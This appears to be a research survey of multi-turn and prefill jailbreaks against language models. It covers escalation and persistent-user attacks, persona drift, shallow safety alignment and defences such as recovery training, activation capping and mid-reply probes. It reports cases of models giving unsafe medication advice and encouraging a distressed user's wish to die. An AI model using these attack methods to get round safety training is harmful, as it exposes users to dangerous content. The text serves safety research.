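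Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 Mini at turn one is less certain than its later collapse. In the 50 Gemini conversations that the physicians checked, they labeled 28% of first replies unsafe, while GPT-4o had labeled 20% unsafe. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the physicians and GPT-4o both found 32%. On the physicians' labels, the two models were only two conversations apart at turn one. Gemini's replies were also much longer, with a median of 577 words against 179, which gives more chances for a drug name to appear.

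The order of the models changed less than this pair suggests. Four of the 28 possible pairs reversed, all of them pairing Gemini or DeepSeek v4 Pro with GPT-5.4 Mini or Llama 4 Maverick. The four models with the lowest unsafe rates at turn one also had the four lowest collapse rates, in the same order. Even among these four, unsafe rates at turn one were a poor guide to how far apart the collapse rates would be. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal unsafe rates at turn one, 20.0% and 20.4%, but their collapse rates were 48.5% and 67.4%.

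The pattern was similar across medical problems. Unsafe first replies ranged from 9% for fever in infants to 43% for complicated sexually transmitted infections. When the first reply was safe, collapse rates were between 54% and 73% for all ten problems. First replies were evidently safer for the most alarming problems, but much of that difference disappeared when the user asked again.

### Whether the follow-ups change the request

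The user's last message changes along with the history at every turn, so the rise from 26.4% to 63.0% doesn't isolate the effect of history.

The type of follow-up question probably matters a great deal. At turn two, after a safe first reply, the unsafe rate was 21.5% for questions about pharmacies and 79.9% for questions that compared the user's case with someone else's treatment, even though the histories had the same number of turns. Jamil and Schmitt did not assign the types at random, so other features of the scenarios may contribute, but the number of turns is unlikely to explain the 58-point gap.

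A more basic problem is that many of the follow-ups would be harmless on their own. A model should normally tell a user which antibiotic doctors use for a sinus infection. Here the answer is unsafe because the user has already described alarming symptoms and said they plan to take whatever the model names. If the first message had no effect on the reply, the model would answer the follow-up and fail the test. The researchers say the results fit models giving too little weight to the intention stated earlier, though the test doesn't identify the cause. In the many-shot experiments, by contrast, the history had too much influence on the reply.

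The results show that a safe first reply is weak evidence that later replies will be safe, but they don't show that repeated asking is what makes models stop refusing. To help find the cause, one further condition could repeat the first message word for word at turn two, and another could put the symptoms, the plan and the follow-up question into a single message with no history. If about 63% of replies to that combined message were unsafe, the wording of the question would explain most of the rise. It would also help to give every model the same safe first reply, since each model's context currently contains its own.

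### Users who explain a harmless purpose

A user can also follow up with information that makes an answer more appropriate. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 5,970 conversations of two to six turns, built from 398 messages that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In two thirds of the conversations, the simulated user explained the purpose or made it clear at some point. In the rest, the user only objected, reworded the question or made small talk.

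The team measured usefulness with a checklist of harmless information that the user needed. First replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. After clarifications, the conversations covered 37.0% to 75.2%. GPT-5.2 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply.

Conversations that began with what Zheng and colleagues call a hard refusal were about as harmful overall as the others. When the user clarified, the average was between 3.0 and 3.3 whether the first reply had given none, some or most of the useful information. They conclude that a refusal at turn one is a poor predictor of the safety of the whole conversation.

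However, their groups are based on usefulness. They count any first reply that covered nothing on the checklist as a hard refusal, which could include a harmful reply that didn't help with the harmless purpose. The harmfulness of the first reply did predict the outcome, and each additional point was associated with 0.56 more points for the conversation. Some of that link is automatic, because the worst reply can be the first one.

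The medical conversations show the same pattern. After an unsafe first reply, 89% of second replies were also unsafe, compared with 54% after a safe one. A first-turn refusal therefore helps predict the next reply, but not nearly well enough to replace a longer test.

Models that looked similar at the start also diverged in these medical conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations with a reply scored 4 or higher, the researchers' threshold for harmful content.

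| Model | First reply only | Whole conversation with clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

The right-hand column can only be equal or higher, because it includes the first reply and extra turns add chances to fail. The average score per reply, which doesn't have this problem, rose from 1.72 at the first turn to 2.56 with clarifications and 2.01 without them, so what the user said mattered more than continuing the conversation. Objecting to a refusal without adding information made replies less useful but no safer.

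Some of the rise in harmfulness may come from the scoring. The scoring prompt contains only one user instruction and one reply, so GPT-5.2 may have rated help as harmful when the user's explanation elsewhere in the conversation had made it appropriate.

The correct behaviour is nearly opposite in the two studies. A model that becomes more permissive after any follow-up would be more useful to users with harmless purposes but fail patients with dangerous plans, while one that never changes its initial response would do the reverse. Neither test alone can show whether a model uses the conversation history well.

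### Conversations that become more harmful

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a steadier decline. It tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Each reply's score was the average of two language models' ratings, from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 at turn one to about 6.5 at turn two and 5.5 at turn three.

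The request changes even more here than in the medication scenarios. In the published example, the user starts with a harmless academic question and ends with an openly harmful one. Almost any model can score 10 on the first question, so part of the drop in scores would appear even if conversation history had no effect. Testing each final message without the earlier turns would show how much of the drop comes from the change in the request.

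Scores also varied widely around the median. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 at all three turns, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. The lowest scores came from models specialised in medicine, several of which scored below 4 by turn three. Their specialised training seems to have contributed to the low scores. II-Medical-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained on medical material, averaged 4.50 over the conversations, compared with 5.60 for the original. The 32-billion-parameter versions averaged 4.85 and 6.40 respectively.

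Three people scored 327 of the replies to check the automatic scores, and their combined scores were within two points of those 76.5% of the time. That agreement is rather loose for judging a single reply, but a four-point fall in the median is too large to be a scoring error.

### When replies get worse through refusals

A model's score can fall without the model giving away more harmful information. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) studied how models talk to children aged 7 to 11. A language model played the child for five turns in each of 100 scenarios. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. The quality score Q is the average of these five scores.

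To measure the change over a conversation, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores:

Q = β₀ + β₁·t + u + ε

t is the turn, β₀ is the overall starting level and β₁ is the average change per turn. The term u lets each conversation have its own level, so that hard and easy scenarios can share one trend, and ε is what remains unexplained. The reported slope is −β₁, the number of points lost per turn. A slope of 0.2 means a loss of 0.8 points between turn one and turn five, and a negative slope means that replies improved.

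A second measure, the peak drop, is the first score minus the lowest later score. Two invented conversations show why both are useful.

| Scores at turns 1 to 5 | Slope | Peak drop |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 4.6, 4.6, 4.4, 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 4.8, 4.8, 3.2, 4.8, 4.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

The slope misses a single bad reply in the middle of a conversation, and it would also have missed the peak at turn two in the medication scenarios. The peak drop detects such a reply, but because it uses the worst of four scores, it tends to be above zero even when there is no trend.

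These are some of the slopes when the models were not told the child's age.

| Model | Content safety | Emotional support | All five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.056 | 0.307 | 0.198 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.067 | 0.292 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.188 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.041 |

Over four steps, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 1.2 points on emotional support and only 0.2 on content safety. Arif and colleagues attribute the overall decline mainly to more generic refusals and less support, particularly in the Llama models. Counting only refusals would have made these models look increasingly cautious, without showing that they were also becoming colder toward a child.

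Their explanation does not fit every model. Qwen3 8B's and DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores fell more on content safety than on support, so their replies may have become less safe in the ordinary sense. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly change how fast quality fell.

The scoring rules contribute to the link between refusals and low quality, because the judge is instructed to lower several of the scores when a refusal lacks an explanation, support or a safe next step. That standard is reasonable when a child has asked about something frightening, but it means that a refusal can lower the quality score while content safety stays high. The simulated child also reacts to each reply and often pushes towards unsuitable topics, so here too the later requests differ from the first.

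## Users who persist or escalate over many turns

A user who wants a harmful answer can escalate, asking for slightly more in each message, or persist, pursuing the same aim after each refusal. When a user escalates, the last request differs from the first, so the model may answer it because of its wording. If the user persists, the aim stays the same, and a model that was right to refuse at the start should still refuse at the end.

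Research on escalation goes back to 2024, when Russinovich, Salem and Eldan reported in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that conversations moving gradually from a harmless opening towards a harmful aim succeeded against every chatbot they tried. Later that year, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* found that multi-turn attacks worked clearly better than single-turn attacks on some models and clearly worse on others, though the sample was small and each prompt ran only once.

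### The same aim in one message or several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 adversarial dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. The user messages are fixed in advance, so they do not react to the model's replies. To test whether the extra turns mattered, the team used a separate tool to write single adversarial messages for the same aims. The dialogues had higher harmful-response rates than the single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages worked least well, six-turn dialogues raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points.

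This comparison was unfair because Song and colleagues filtered the dialogues for success. They accepted a newly written dialogue only if it drew harmful answers in at least 75% of trials on four open models, and they rewrote or discarded the rest. They describe no such filter for the single messages. Suppose someone writes 100 dialogues and 100 single messages, and 20 of each work reliably. If they keep only the 20 working dialogues but all 100 messages, a second test will show success rates of 100% and 20%, although the two formats are equally effective. Picking the five categories with the lowest single-message rates exaggerates the gap further, since some of those rates will have been low by chance.

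A smaller test in the same paper avoids most of this filtering. The team had its trained generators turn 50 new harmful requests into dialogues. These are the harmful-response rates in percent.

| Model | Original message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The dialogues still did better, but only by about seven points on average, and the longer ones did no better than the shorter ones. Some of this gap may come from wording rather than the multi-turn format, because the generators reworded the requests for the dialogues but not for the single messages.

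Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, found much larger gaps without selecting only successful conversations. They presented each of 132 harmful projects to a model either in one message or through a conversation, with a simulated user following a plan of typically about four steps. Harm scores were higher in the conversations than in the single messages, rising from 10% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3 4B and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini.

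However, Guo and colleagues chose projects that divide naturally into at least three stages, which suits the multi-turn version. Each message in that version also asks for only part of the project, and some parts may look harmless. The result shows that a model can help with a project in pieces after refusing it whole, but not that the earlier turns made the model more willing to answer the later ones. Multi-turn attacks can also score higher simply because they have a larger search budget, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes.

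### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis studied persistence over much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the user, so the two sides were equally capable. This copy was instructed to keep pursuing the original aim.

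In the first experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request. The simulated user then wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching. The number of messages doubled at every step, so there were 2 first replies, 8 second replies and, at depth 11, 2,048 sixth replies, each ending one path through the tree. The researchers built ten trees for each model and request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

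A full tree to depth 101 would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths, so for the second experiment the researchers sampled conversations that did not branch, 50 under each of 50 random seeds, or 2,500 for each model and request. Attack studies generally stop at the first success, but these conversations continued after unsafe replies, so the safe-response rate at each depth covers every conversation. The table gives these rates in percent.

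| Model and request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 (depth 11) | Reply 51 (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Salmani and Lewis place the start of the decline at around depth 3 or 4. Depth 3 is the second reply, so the decline began almost as soon as the user asked again. In the medication scenarios, too, most first failures after a safe opening came at the second turn. Averaged over the six rows, the safe-response rate fell by 47 points between the first and sixth replies and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A six-turn test would have caught most of the decline, but not how low the rates eventually went.

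The starting rates in the first column are imprecise because each is based on only 20 first replies, two per tree. A rate of 85%, for example, means 17 of 20. A model that gave unsafe first replies 10% of the time would still produce 20 safe ones in a row about 12% of the time. The paper gives identical first-reply rates for the long experiment, possibly because it reused the earlier figures.

The 2,048 replies at depth 11 are not independent either. Each of the two first replies leads to half of them, so if one first reply concedes something, 1,024 paths inherit the concession. The ten trees are the closest thing to separate runs, but the results table gives only their average. Salmani and Lewis do say the pattern was consistent across seeds. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain falls of 39 to 57 points by the sixth reply in all six cases.

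The study used only two requests, so it can show that such a decline happens but not how common it is, as the researchers acknowledge. A long conversation does not always make replies less safe. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the unmodified models kept consistently high safety scores in 116 conversations of 20 turns.

### Milder messages and less safe replies

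Salmani and Lewis argue that the decline depends on the history, because the replies became less safe while the simulated user's messages became safer. If the latest message alone determined the reply, safer messages should have brought safer replies. Llama Guard, which labelled both, marked many of the user's messages unsafe and most of the replies safe early on. After about depth 30 to 40, the share of safe user messages stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the share of safe replies was lower and fell further near the end.

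They caution that a user may still be pursuing the harmful aim in a message that Llama Guard labels safe, through indirect wording or a reference to something earlier. The history then supplies part of the message's meaning, so an unsafe answer doesn't prove that the earlier turns have weakened the model's refusals. One way to check would be to rewrite late user messages as self-contained requests and put them to the model in a new chat. If the model refused them there but answered them at depth 80, the history would be affecting its refusals as well as supplying meaning.

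The user's messages may also have become milder because the copy playing the user dropped the role. Guo and colleagues warn that safety-trained models may break character or refuse when asked to play a malicious user, so they trained a separate user model for part of their work.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) offers some evidence that models trained as assistants favour harmless content even when predicting what a user will write. In the test, a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful task, and the message breaks off just before the result. An unbiased model would give each outcome a probability of 50%, and models came close to that before assistant training. After assistant training, Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome about 83% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 54%. The effect was slightly reversed in one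 small Gemma model.

If the simulated user did lose interest in the harmful aim, the unsafe replies are harder to attribute to the user's latest message, which supports Salmani and Lewis's argument. But the later turns would then no longer test persistence.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself could have side effects too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. When both speakers were the same model, the conversations drifted towards a style characteristic of that model, even when the researchers removed the opposing roles. They did not measure safety, but some of what happens by depth 101 may be specific to a model talking to itself. Using a different model as the user would test this.

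Relying on a single judge is another weakness, because Llama Guard's errors depend on the model it is judging. When people checked samples of the MultiBreak replies, they found that an earlier version of Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B but only 2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Judges can also disagree widely. On one older set of dialogues, Song and colleagues report a harmful-response rate for GPT-5 of 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 52% with GPT-4o-mini.

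If Llama Guard had simply become stricter as conversations grew longer, it should have marked both roles as less safe. The curves moved apart, so greater strictness doesn't explain the result unless Llama Guard treats the two roles differently. Llama Guard may still have made errors on later replies. Short refusals are easy to label correctly, but if later replies discussed the topic without revealing anything dangerous, it may have wrongly flagged some of them. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels based on the full conversation with labels based on single turns, but they report no figures.

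They also don't report a control with a harmless conversation of the same length, in which the model would chat about something unrelated for 50 turns and then receive the original request. A low safe-response rate in this control would suggest that length was responsible, while a rate near the starting level would suggest that the user's repeated requests or the model's earlier answers were.

Evidence from factual questions suggests that a user's pressure can keep affecting a model while it remains in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured how far models stayed from their normal behaviour after users had pushed them towards false answers. The gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 without the medium and strong pressure turns, and 0.00 without any pressure turns. When the user took back the claims but the history stayed, behaviour returned to normal in only 2 of 14 combinations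 of model and dataset. Refusals may not follow the same pattern, but a similar experiment on the 101-message conversations would be simple to run.

### Consistency with earlier concessions

Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model may keep conceding because it has already conceded. In the medication scenarios, the second reply was much more likely to be unsafe if the first one was. That fits their suggestion, but it could also mean that some scenarios are harder to refuse at every turn.

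A stronger test would replay the same user messages and change only the model's earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this for ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement and had the model regenerate its final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

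Shortening the context did not explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the improvement was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements as long as the originals. The researchers also replaced one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations, but most replacements changed nothing. If refusals work similarly, a few particular concessions may matter much more than the total number of turns.

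Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested harmful requests on older models in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They kept the final request the same and found that the models complied less often when the history was shorter or contained a refusal.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of Llama 3 8B, and of a version that other researchers had hardened against harmful requests, to study why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the models' representations of harmful and harmless replies, and it was more than 99% accurate on single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five escalating conversations and varied how many earlier turns came before it.

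When the researchers put more of the conversation before the same reply, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful. The drop was usually sharpest when they added the first earlier turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that each message in an escalating conversation looks harmless in its context, so the model never reaches the internal state that normally leads to a refusal.

They also placed the whole earlier conversation inside a single user message, so that nothing marked the assistant's replies as the model's own. The result was almost identical. This suggests that the text of the earlier concessions affects the model regardless of who appears to have written it, and that the model isn't defending a position because it once took it. But the experiment covers only five conversations and models of one size. G. and Lindsey found that signs of self-recognition were strongest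 in much larger models, which might respond differently to their own concessions.

The hardened model also shows that protection against single messages can carry over poorly to conversations. In earlier tests of the same defence, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8%. Automated escalation succeeded in 54% of attempts, although the attacker could use up to ten turns and go back to try again up to ten times.

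### Drift away from the assistant persona

A long conversation might also gradually move a model away from its usual character, the careful assistant, towards one less inclined to refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded its average internal activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

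The team then had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed within the normal range for the assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI and self-awareness. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users, none of which was trying to get a harmful answer.

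The drift depended on what the user said, not simply on the number of turns. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Practical questions, technical explanations and editing kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on their own nature moved them away from it.

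A model that had left the assistant role could also return to it. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a criminal and gave harmful answers, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated samples.

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely. The first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation. Models at the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon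 are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers also limited the drift directly, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the activations h by the rule

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the position is 0.5, the rule moves the activations 1.5 units towards the assistant. If the position is 3, it does nothing. The team set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

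Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers measured this reduction on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, not on long conversations. They chose the layers and τ after comparing many settings, so the ones they chose might do somewhat less well on new prompts.

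The evidence on long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Qwen increasingly endorsed a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user said relatives were worried. In another, Llama responded to a lonely user's growing despair by encouraging their wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. These cases show that capping can help in a long conversation, but they don't measure how often it does.

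Persona drift seems a weaker explanation for Salmani and Lewis's results. Their requests were about medicine and weapons, and practical questions of that kind tended to keep models close to the assistant persona. But a persistent user may also have argued with the model about its rules, which did cause drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations. Salmani and Lewis withheld their transcripts for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot check how often users argued this way. All three of their models have open weights, so someone could compute an Assistant Axis for each and see whether the replies moved along it as they became less safe.

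## Replies whose opening words are already written

A fifty-one-turn conversation changes the user's wording, the length of the context and the model's own past replies all at once. The shortest kind of history changes none of these. A researcher writes the first few tokens of the reply, and the model continues as if it had begun the answer itself. The usual notation is

y ~ π(· | x, y≤k)

where x is the request, y≤k is the first k tokens of a reply that the researcher has chosen, π gives the model's probabilities for what comes next, and y is the continuation sampled from them. When k is 0, the model answers normally.

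Varying k, the number of prefilled tokens, allows an unusually well-controlled comparison. The request and the right response stay the same, no user argues with the model, and the added tokens are too few to strain the context window. A researcher can also cut one harmful answer after 5, 10 and 20 tokens, so that each longer prefill contains the shorter ones. The one flaw is that a longer prefill also reveals more harmful material, so raising k changes more than the position from which the model continues.

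### The effect of the first few tokens

Several groups were using prefilled replies as a jailbreak by 2024. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how the effect grows with the number of prefilled tokens, k. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, then started Llama 2 7B Chat's and Gemma 7B's replies with the first k tokens of those answers. As k increased, the rate of harmful responses, as judged by GPT-4, rose from near zero to over 50%.

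The table gives the rates for Llama 2 7B Chat, in percent, before and after a remedy that the same researchers devised.

| Prefilled tokens | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Without a prefill, the original model's rate was under 2%. Prefilling five tokens, only a few words, produces most of the rise, and going from 20 to 40 tokens adds less than a percentage point. Claude 2.0 needed around 128 example dialogues to reach comparable rates, though on different requests.

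### Evidence that safety training is shallow

Qi and colleagues call the cause shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. The arithmetic of text generation allows this. The probability of a particular harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h>1 | x, h₁)

Training can make an answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability falls to one in 10,000, while the probability of the rest of the answer given that token stays at one in two. The model will then give the answer once in 20,000 tries, and an ordinary safety test will find nothing wrong. If someone writes the first token for the model, the answer appears half the time.

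Real refusals depended heavily on their openings. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 97% with a single phrase. The researchers then gave refusal openings to the base models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model's harmful-response rate fell from 69% to between 2 and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85% to between 1 and 14%. A base model has learned that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

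To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time, along the harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities:

D = Σ π_chat(v) · log(π_chat(v) / π_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. In an invented example with two possible tokens, if the chat model gives a refusal word a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.7. If the two models give a later word 30% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.006. The measured divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones, for both Llama and Gemma.

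Text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, which could make any two models' predictions more similar. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the recovery training raised the divergence at later tokens.

An experiment with further training supports this more directly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 88%, and the model's predictions changed most in the first few tokens. When the researchers strongly penalized changes to its predictions for the first five tokens and weakly penalized changes for later ones, the rate after the full training was 4.6%, compared with 89% without these penalties.

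Training is shallow partly because people who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

The weakness also matters when nobody can prefill a reply, because adversarial suffixes typically work by making an opening that agrees to the request more likely, and sampling sometimes produces one by chance.

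### Training on replies that start badly and recover

The remedy was to train on the missing kind of example. Each one joined a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Half the time k was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 such examples and mixed in ordinary requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that it would keep answering those as before. The training minimized

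0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term rewards refusing from wherever the harmful answer breaks off, and the second rewards leaving ordinary behaviour alone.

After the training, harmful-response rates with 5 to 40 prefilled tokens fell below 5%. The training also helped against jailbreaks that don't prefill the reply. On the same requests, the success rate fell from 37% to 18% for adversarial suffixes and from 55% to 11% for varied sampling settings. In a general test of answer quality against a reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

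That quality test did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which used recovery training as a comparison, tested 50 such questions. The effect of recovery training evidently depends on the model. The share of questions answered fell sharply on the Llama models, from 98% to 26% on Llama 3 8B and from 72% to 30% on Llama 2 7B, but it stayed at 100% on Gemma 2 9B and rose slightly on Qwen2.5 14B.

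These results also cannot show what happens at lengths beyond those used in training, because all four tested values of k fall within the training range of 1 to 100 tokens. The Llama training against example dialogues left the same question open.

### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the openings to 2,500 tokens, which is several pages. To get harmful replies this long, they fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four public test sets, with replies averaging over 3,500 tokens. They cut these replies at various lengths, had the tested model continue them, and looked for typical refusal phrases in its first 50 tokens. They report the results as refusal rates, so a model that drifted into harmless text, or refused after 60 tokens, would count as not refusing.

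Prefilling 25 tokens of the reply cut refusal rates on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. With longer prefills, the open models almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused slightly more often, but still less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, and its rate fell towards 0–15% as the prefill grew.

Recovery training looked much weaker over this range. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training refused between 47 and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original refused at most 1.3%. Models with this training refused about 40% on average. Some protection carried over to prefills five times longer than any in training, but a defence that had seemed nearly complete at 40 tokens now failed about half the time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies used different models, texts and measures.

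The protection was also fragile. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

A 500-token prefill can matter in practice even though whoever writes it already has part of the answer. The published examples for Claude Sonnet 4 include prefills of 100 to 200 tokens with little specific content, after which the model wrote far more detailed material of its own. Long prefills also test whether a model can recognize harm in what it is currently writing, an ability that matters whatever caused the harmful reply.

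### Giving the model a second start

Safety training repeatedly places a refusal straight after the control tokens that open an assistant message, so the model learns to refuse at that position. In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues use this by inserting those tokens again in the middle of a reply. The model then behaves as if it were starting a new message, with its half-written harmful answer still in its context, and often refuses.

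In the first version of the method, called rethinking, software pauses the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. It adds the opening tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses, the user receives the refusal and the reply ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and continues the original.

The second version passes the model's activations at the inserted tokens to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate there and clearly less accurate at the last token of the reply itself. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long reply.

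With the probe, refusal rates stayed near 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models. The results of rethinking depended more on the model. At 500 tokens, it brought Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%.

Anthropic's interface does not expose activations, so rethinking was the only method the team could test on Claude Sonnet 4. They approximated it by adding another assistant message after the prefilled one. The refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every length on all four test sets. The same model had earlier continued most of these replies without refusing, so the prefill had not removed its ability to recognize the harm. The result resembles the one for SafeEnd, where a refusal placed just before the reply worked far better than one placed earlier.

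The probe's near-perfect results need some qualification. The probe stops the reply from outside the model, and the researchers count this as a refusal. Its harmful training texts also came from the same kind of jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless ones came from elsewhere, so it may partly have learned to recognize that model's style. But style can't explain all of its success, because other jailbreaks, which led Gemma 2 9B to write harmful replies in its own words, succeeded in only 2% of attempts with the probe, compared with 77% without it.

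The method protects a system only if its operator wants it, since anyone running an open model can switch it off. Even when it is on, a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the reply.

### What happens inside the model

*Any-Depth Alignment* suggests that a model can continue a harmful reply while still detecting the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that models represent a harmful request as equally harmful with and without a prefill. This has to be true at the request's own tokens, because such models process text from left to right and the prefill comes after the request.

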